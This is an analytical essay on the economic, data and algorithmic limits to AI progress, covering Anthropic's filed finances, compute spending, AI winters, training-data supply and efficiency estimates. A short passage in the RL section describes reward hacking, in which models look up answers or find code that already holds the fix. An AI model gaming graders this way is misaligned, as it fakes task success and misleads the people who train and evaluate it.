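Anthropic's figures are better documented because the company published them in the filings for its initial public offering (IPO), and US law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings. The 2026 figures are still unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In 2026, it was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third.

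Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the filing cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this was mostly an accounting effect. Notes that investors can convert into shares gained value as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that gain as a loss for the company.

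OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts and aims to go public in 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, growing at roughly the same rate as the company's compute. Audited accounts don't back up these figures. Higher figures for 2026 come from unnamed sources, as does the $1.25 trillion valuation for OpenAI's current fundraising reported in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

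### From revenue to compute and back

Better models bring in revenue and attract investors, the money pays for more compute, and the compute makes the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model of AI progress. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. Several links with elasticities slightly below 1 can therefore make the whole loop much weaker. For example, if the loop runs from capability to revenue, spending, compute and back to capability, and each of these four links has an elasticity of 0.8, a 1 per cent gain in capability comes back as a gain of only 0.41 per cent.

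Competition can pass much of the benefit of a better model to customers, leaving developers less money for data centres. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A shortage of chips also reduces how much compute each dollar buys. If models improve mainly at optimising AI software and much less at the work that other businesses pay for, research may speed up without bringing in much more revenue.

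The economic loop is also slow, because it can take years for customers to adopt a model and for suppliers to then make the chips and build the data centre. A loop in software alone could take weeks or months, since a laboratory can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. The economic loop would therefore add little to a takeoff that lasted only a year.

Investors' money lets AI companies buy compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, more than four times its revenue for the year so far. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in a record share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The compute it will have in 2028 therefore depends at least as much on what investors expected in 2026 as on what customers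 paid.

A laboratory can also rent existing chips at short notice. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute this way in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. This was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Short-term rental moves chips to the laboratory that will pay the most but does not increase the world's supply.

The cheaper long-term contracts carry a different risk. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. Its commitments came to $900.9 billion in November, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and some run until 2045. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the payments due in the year to September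 2027 at $70.7 billion. If revenue stayed at its October level, they would take 87 per cent of it. Anthropic can afford them comfortably only if it keeps growing, and Tully calculates that it cannot cancel about 70 per cent, by value, of the largest contracts.

Some of the investment also returns to the investors as payment for chips and compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Nvidia, Broadcom and five other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the IPO. When a chip company invests in a laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on chips, the chip company's sales rise without any new customer for AI. Payments from the businesses that use Claude are therefore better evidence of demand than chip sales.

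### The limit set by economic output

Spending can't grow by 77 per cent a year for long, because it would soon outgrow the economy. The figures below assume that US output, now about $32 trillion a year, grows 5 per cent a year, including inflation, and that the four companies' spending keeps growing at its 2026 rate.

| Year | Spending | US output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $32.0 trillion | 2.3% |
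| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | $33.6 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | $35.3 trillion | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | $37.0 trillion | 10.9% |

Spending would pass 5 per cent of US output in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 100 per cent in 2034. All private investment in the United States, including housing, is less than a fifth of output, so even the 2029 figure would require diverting more than half of that investment to data centres or borrowing enormous sums from abroad.

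The comparison is rough because the four companies also build in other countries and invest in things other than AI, while the table leaves out other data centre builders, such as SpaceX. But fast exponential growth limits the effect of errors in the starting figure. If only half of the spending counted, each date would be just 16 months later.

The slowdown will probably start earlier, because the companies will run short of cash. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the large data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. Even this upper figure is below the table's $1.28 trillion. If the four companies could invest only the cash from their operations, and that cash kept growing by 24 per cent a year, their spending would reach 5 per cent of output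 in 2031 and 10 per cent in 2035.

Compute would still grow faster than spending, because chips improve. If chip performance at a given price improves by a factor of 1.38 a year, a budget that grows by 24 per cent a year buys about 1.7 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. That is well below the recent growth factor of 2.5 a year.

A good reply to the argument from output is that AI could raise output itself. If AI systems did a large part of the economy's work, output might grow much faster than 5 per cent, and a fixed share of it would buy more compute every year. Investors might also accept spending more than 10 per cent of output on data centres if these were replacing much of the workforce.

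This reply is much weaker if spending keeps growing at its present rate. Spending would stay a constant share of output only if output also grew by 77 per cent a year. If output grew 15 per cent a year from now on, three times the rate in the table, spending would pass 10 per cent of output in 2030 instead of 2029. AI would also have to raise output before the extra income could pay for chips, unless investors paid in advance again. Spending growth seems very likely to slow before 2030, and how sharply it slows depends on how much useful work AI is doing by then.

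### AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed before, leading to periods that historians call AI winters. The first began with disappointments in the 1960s. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and agencies withdrew most of their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that AI methods worked on toy problems but failed on larger ones, and Britain limited its funding to a few universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also cut funding at about the same time.

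Companies started funding AI again in the 1980s. They bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and special computers to run them. In 1987 the market for those computers collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI budget again.

The winters delayed ideas much more than hardware. They slowed research mainly by driving people away. Projects ended early, students chose other subjects, and some researchers who stayed called their work something else. Hardware kept improving because banks, offices and later video-game players paid for better chips. The small group that kept working on neural networks eventually got far more computing power than AI budgets had ever paid for.

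A fall in investment now would hit hardware first. AI companies are the main customers for the most advanced memory and packaging, so no other industry would keep those production lines growing. Compute would grow much more slowly, even though existing chips would keep working. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold last year, from 1 unit to 2.6, companies would add about 4 units this year at the present trend. If they instead added 0.8 units, half as many as last year, the stock would grow by about 30 per cent instead of 150.

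Researchers' jobs would be safer than in the earlier AI winters, because the laboratories now have paying customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter covered 97 per cent of its operating expenses. The company could probably keep most of its researchers without new investors, though it might have to renegotiate contracts for future compute. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would still have the chips, and other laboratories could rent them, probably at lower prices. Researchers would still have new ideas, but less new compute to test them with.

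*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide sell-off of AI shares in the autumn of 2026 by investors who doubted that data centres would pay for themselves quickly enough. Higher borrowing costs added to their caution. Within a week, some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. These doubts did not stop the company from raising money, and it completed its record share sale a few weeks later.

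## Training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens of English make about 80 words. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A larger model has more parameters and needs more text to set them well. Developers who buy more chips to train larger models therefore need more text, but the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than chip production.

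### How much text a model needs

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With a hundred times as much compute, the same rule gives 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The need for data grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute each year requires twice as much text each year.

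By this rule, the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens. Developers often overtrain, meaning they use well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers. At five times the usual ratio, a run with the same compute needs 2.2 times as many tokens.

### The supply of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text exists and when a single training run would use all of it. The 2024 revision put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives around 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

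Much of the available text is too low in quality to be useful for training. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* assumes that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of it, but that training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much data. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. A summary of the study gives 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

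The stock of text grows by at most 10 per cent a year, while the largest datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged that trend with a projection based on compute, and estimated that training runs would use up the stock in 2028 (median), probably between 2026 and 2032. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward by a year. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* recounts that in the 2022 version of their paper they expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, and that developers then got better at reusing the data they had.

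Published dataset sizes allow a rough check. The first three figures below come from a table by Epoch AI. The GLM-5 figure comes from *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper on database queries, and the last comes from the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
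| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The forecast started from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year would bring that to 58 trillion in 2026. Published dataset sizes are a little over half of that and haven't grown since Qwen3. If growth resumed now at the old rate, datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2029.

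However, the 2025 and 2026 models in the table are all Chinese, and the leading American laboratories don't publish their figures. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger number looks more like an estimate based on compute than a count. So 2028 is still a reasonable central date, though it may be a year too early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also projects that internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028.

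### Repeated, filtered and private text

Repeating text requires only more compute, but the model learns less from each pass. According to experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, either repeating text or adding computer code can make up for the loss of as much as 75 per cent of the text. Filtering can improve the model but shrinks the supply. In one study, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of a large web collection. A developer who filters that strictly has to repeat the remaining text many more times. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition and filtering, so neither changes the 2028 date.

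Training on all the private text in social networks and messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, though each of the two holds on the order of a quadrillion tokens. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single developer has access to all the text. Paying people to write new text is worse value. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

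### Synthetic data

Models can write training text in enormous quantities. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Producing training text this way mainly requires compute, both to generate the text and to filter out the bad parts.

A model tends to reproduce common patterns in its training data and leave out rare ones. If each new model is trained on the previous one's output, more of the rare patterns disappear each time and the text becomes increasingly uniform. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can filter out mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned entirely from machine-generated attempts at geometry problems.

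A related method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation probably helps followers more than the leader.

### Tasks with automatic grading

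In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model works inside an environment, such as a folder of code containing a bug or a copy of a shopping website. The grader can check a bug fix by running the program's tests. The model can make unlimited attempts, but somebody has to build the tasks.

In a common form of RL, the model tries the same task many times and learns from the differences between attempts. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that buyers want tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. With a 2 per cent success rate, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 6 per cent when the success rate is 0.1 per cent. RL therefore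 depends on earlier training to make the model good enough to solve the task occasionally.

Prices vary widely. The dollar prices for tasks and the Slack copy come from Barber and Denain's interviews, and the price of a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The yuan prices for recordings of people at work come from 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

| Item | Usual price |
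|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Record of one user's actions | 1,000–3,000 yuan |
| Record of a complete piece of work | about 10,000 yuan |

The compute used to train a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 in total. If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Mechanize sells RL environments and uses this figure to argue for expensive ones. Its token price also looks closer to what customers pay than to a laboratory's own cost, so $2,400 may be too high.

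Laboratories can afford all this. In September 2025 Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was $19 billion. Mercor, one of the largest data suppliers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

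Quality is harder to buy. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may look up the answer online, or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Even well-known tasks can have bad graders. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after it examined 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Suppliers can hire more experts, but the more they hire, the harder it gets to check the experts' work.

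### Why mathematics and coding gained most

A computer can check a numerical answer or run a set of software tests in seconds, at almost no cost, and get the same result each time. Mathematics often needs no training environment, and coding environments are cheap to set up. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that when OpenAI used RL to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the largest gains were in areas with checkable answers.

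Biology often lacks this kind of feedback. Chan and colleagues expect that progress there may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier results from the real world. Suppose an experiment takes two weeks and costs $1,000. Sixty-four attempts at one task would cost $64,000, before any repeats to average out the noise. A laboratory could run the attempts side by side, but each round of feedback would still take two weeks, so 100 rounds would take almost four years. Developers can also write graded questions about past experiments, but these only cover what somebody has already tested.

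### Transfer to other tasks

The lag would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on other tasks, and there is some evidence that it does. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. But a photograph's location is also checkable, so this example is weak evidence of improvement on tasks that call for judgment.

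The 2026 evidence is mostly indirect and suggests that training in one area partly transfers to others. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that RL made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data supplier, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for RL environments, said there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for mathematics, coding and other areas before combining them into one model. This suggests that training in one area was not enough for the rest, although separate versions may simply have been easier to manage.

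Laboratories' purchases are perhaps the best clue to how well skills transfer between tasks. Laboratories would have little reason to pay $300,000 for a replica of Slack if practice at coding taught a model to use office software equally well. But direct practice could be worth the money even if transfer were substantial.

Developers also try to score work that requires judgment. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a scoring guide for good slides. Such guides extend RL to work without a single right answer, but the model learns to satisfy the guide, which may leave out part of what makes slides good. METR's November tests suggest that judgment remains a weak point for models.

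### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the progress compute can't explain comes from better data, though forecasters often attribute it to better algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as much data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge also points out that Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI were each earning roughly $1 billion a year, which he estimates came mostly from AI laboratories.

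He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes testing his claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

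This supports Millidge, but less firmly than the ratio suggests. If the two gains multiplied, they would give a 44-fold gain. The measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the two seem to overlap. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 50 million times as much. Small models benefit more from careful filtering, while many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable. The experiment also left out synthetic data and RL.

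Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, seem to disagree. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, they found that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as more data because models get more out of each token. If that continues, models will get more out of the same stock of text every year, and a shortage need not hold back progress.

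The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A cleaner dataset, like a better method, makes each token more useful, so a statistical model can easily attribute gains from better data to better methods. The positions also concern different measures of progress, since Ho and colleagues tested how well models predict standard texts, whereas Millidge has in mind benchmarks that developers can target with special data. Anson Ho has since moved partway towards Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that most of the progress might come from data quality, but he isn't fully convinced, because studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

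Millidge is probably right that forecasts should account for data separately, but its exact share of progress is uncertain. The share matters because progress from data has different limits from other progress. Most of the datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment are selections from the same web collection, and developers can only improve the selection so far. After that, they would have to use synthetic data or pay for new material. Millidge expects human-level AI somewhat later for this reason. He argues that if experts have to prepare examples and environments for every skill, the models still lack the general ability to learn that human-level AI would need, and that covering every skill by hand would be slow and very expensive.

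Automated researchers could ease the shortage of training data. Researchers find better data largely by trial and error, training small models on different selections of it and comparing their scores. AI systems could run many such trials. The shortage might then delay human-level AI, but data might improve much faster once human-level AI arrived. Trials on a computer would do little, however, for skills that need feedback from a laboratory.

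## Better algorithms and missing breakthroughs

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, running at about 1.5 trillion instructions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Six years later the program Deep Junior drew a match with him at about a hundredth of that speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon used this hundredfold gain in their 2012 paper to show what better algorithms can do without new chips. The gain averages a factor of 2.2 a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The figure is rough because Deep Blue did much of its work on custom chess chips, whose operations are hard to compare with ordinary instructions.

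Modern estimates use the same method, comparing how much compute successive systems need to reach a chosen result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. The paper also cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical software. Over several decades, the gains from better algorithms in these areas were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

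### Estimates for language models

For a language model, the fixed result is either a benchmark score or the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a sample of text. The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI. The second estimate in the table uses the benchmark scale behind the ECI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

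| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The first two ranges are 95 per cent intervals and the third is an 80 per cent interval. The choice between the central figures matters a lot, because over five years a threefold annual gain makes training about 240 times more efficient, while a tenfold gain makes it 100,000 times more efficient. This difference equals more than four years of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fourfold a year.

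The rise from 3 to 10 doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 study looked only at pretraining and measured progress by the loss. Benchmark scores also reflect later training, and data that developers chose because it resembles the benchmarks. Ho's guess covers the later stages in full, including the reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models. On tests of science and mathematics, that step raised scores about as much as using ten times more compute for pretraining would have. That gain may have been a one-off, and outsiders don't have enough data to say how fast the later stages have improved since.

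Both of the usual methods for measuring algorithmic progress have serious weaknesses. One compares models with similar scores to see how quickly the training compute needed to reach that score falls. There are few such models, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

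The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions about how they differ. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which isn't true. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

Sources agree to some extent on the pace of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given result takes to halve: eight months from Epoch AI's original figure, six months from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from the falling price of running open models. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and the last one is not based on training. A threefold improvement a year is a reasonable estimate for pretraining.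 The figure for all training is probably higher, but Ho admits that his guess of tenfold could easily change.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho is also suspicious of the fast estimates because, at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Better data is part of the explanation. To find the rest, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs themselves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

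They began with a small modern transformer, the standard design for language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested, for example, how the model keeps track of word order and how the training program adjusts the parameters. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even allowing for better data and other changes that the team didn't test, the total stayed below 100. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

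The next experiments explained much of the gap. The team trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of up to 20 million. LSTMs were the standard language networks before 2017. They read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. In both designs the loss fell with compute according to

L = 1.9 + k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. The 1.9 is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. This looks like a small difference, but to halve the removable part of the loss, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute and a transformer only about 1,700 times.

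The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models could reach, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute of 2017. By contrast, a transformer without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same share of compute in large and small runs.

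A second change, in how developers split compute between model size and training text, also matters more at large scale. Before DeepMind published its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter in 2022, many developers followed OpenAI's advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under that advice, a hundredfold increase in compute meant 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text, while DeepMind's rule raises each about tenfold. The old advice therefore wasted more compute on larger runs.

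Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| New balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total works out to a 2.1-fold gain a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, an error in the extrapolation, or many small untested innovations may account for the difference. A developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

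This makes the usual measure of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs of the same size, but not at all when compared with last year's transformer. Some of the progress that forecasters attribute to a steady stream of inventions could come from a single 2017 invention, the transformer, whose advantage increased as compute budgets grew.

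The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is five orders of magnitude beyond them. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few people have tried. But in every variation the team calculated, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

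*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion about exponents. Ho and his colleagues allowed the exponents to change over time, but the estimates barely moved, and this version of their model predicted new data little better than one with no algorithmic progress. The experiments seem more trustworthy on this point because they can vary compute alone. In historical data, compute and the date rise together, so a statistical model can't easily distinguish an algorithm that helps large runs from one that merely came later. A 2021 study of speech recognition also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do.

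### Better algorithms without more compute

If algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, a shortage of chips would slow both factors in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Instead of multiplying algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, they suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is fixed at 2. With A at 4, the smaller number is 2 and capability is 2 × 2 = 4. If researchers raise A to 400, the smaller number is still 2, so capability stays at 4. The ordinary formula, A × T, would have given a rise from 8 to 800.

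The better algorithms can still raise capability if compute grows later. When T rises to 20, capability is 80 with the old algorithms and 400 with the new ones. Algorithms can therefore pile up unused during a chip shortage, just as chips can while an idea is missing.

Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because they expected large runs. While budgets were growing, they had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. If budgets stopped growing, they would probably look for such methods, as many university groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection themselves and conclude that fast progress on fixed compute may still be possible.

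Two observations suggest that the extreme case is too pessimistic. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss also fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to algorithmic progress, although better data probably accounts for some of it. The truth probably lies between the two formulas, with better algorithms helping at any scale but helping more when compute grows too.

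Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts algorithms' dependence on scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work unless governments also limit compute, since a developer can get more out of a known algorithm by training a larger model.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Depletion of low-hanging fruit was one of the speed bumps on the 2012 list. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured it across several industries by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in growth per researcher in farming and medicine.

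Economists often describe this with an equation that Cunningham and colleagues also apply to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort, λ measures how much an increase in effort raises the rate of discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, percentage growth slows over time when effort is constant.

For example, let λ and β both equal 1, and suppose that efficiency triples each year because research effort does too. Efficiency then doubles every 7.6 months. If the laboratories stopped expanding their research, the next three doublings would take 11, 22 and 44 months. A forecast based on the old trend would soon be far too optimistic.

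AI shows roughly the same pattern as chips. Its efficiency has grown fairly steadily while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have multiplied. Progress can still be fast under this pattern, since chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of chip researchers doubled just over four times. The same ratio for AI (the returns to research effort) is much less certain, partly because the efficiency estimates are so uncertain.

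Some kinds of improvement also have a hard ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research on that program can at most double its speed on the same chip. There is no comparable known limit on reducing the number of training examples a model needs. People learn many skills from far fewer examples than models do, so there may be a lot left to gain.

### Breakthroughs as events

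Large ideas arrive unevenly, but an equation with smooth growth leaves this out. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, one design from 2017 accounts for almost three-quarters of all doublings over eleven years.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer that year. It replaces the LSTM's running summary with attention, a mechanism that computes how strongly each token in a passage bears on the others. During training it processes all the tokens at once, which suits AI chips because they do many multiplications in parallel.

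Reasoning models are the other clear case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of steps before answering. Until then, most improvement had come from larger models and better data. Developers could now also improve a model by training it on problems with checkable answers and, when it was answering questions, letting it work longer on each one.

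Both breakthroughs built on earlier ideas. Researchers had added attention to older networks several years before 2017, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A known idea may not work until there is enough compute.

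This also makes breakthroughs hard to recognise. The transformer's advantage in small runs was modest, and a laboratory that tests a new design only at that scale may discard something valuable. Many other changes look good in small tests and then fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Laboratories therefore still need some large, expensive experiments to test new ideas.

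Once somebody has shown that an idea works, others can copy it quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and used less training compute. So it probably matters little which laboratory finds the next breakthrough, and one that misses it won't delay the field for long.

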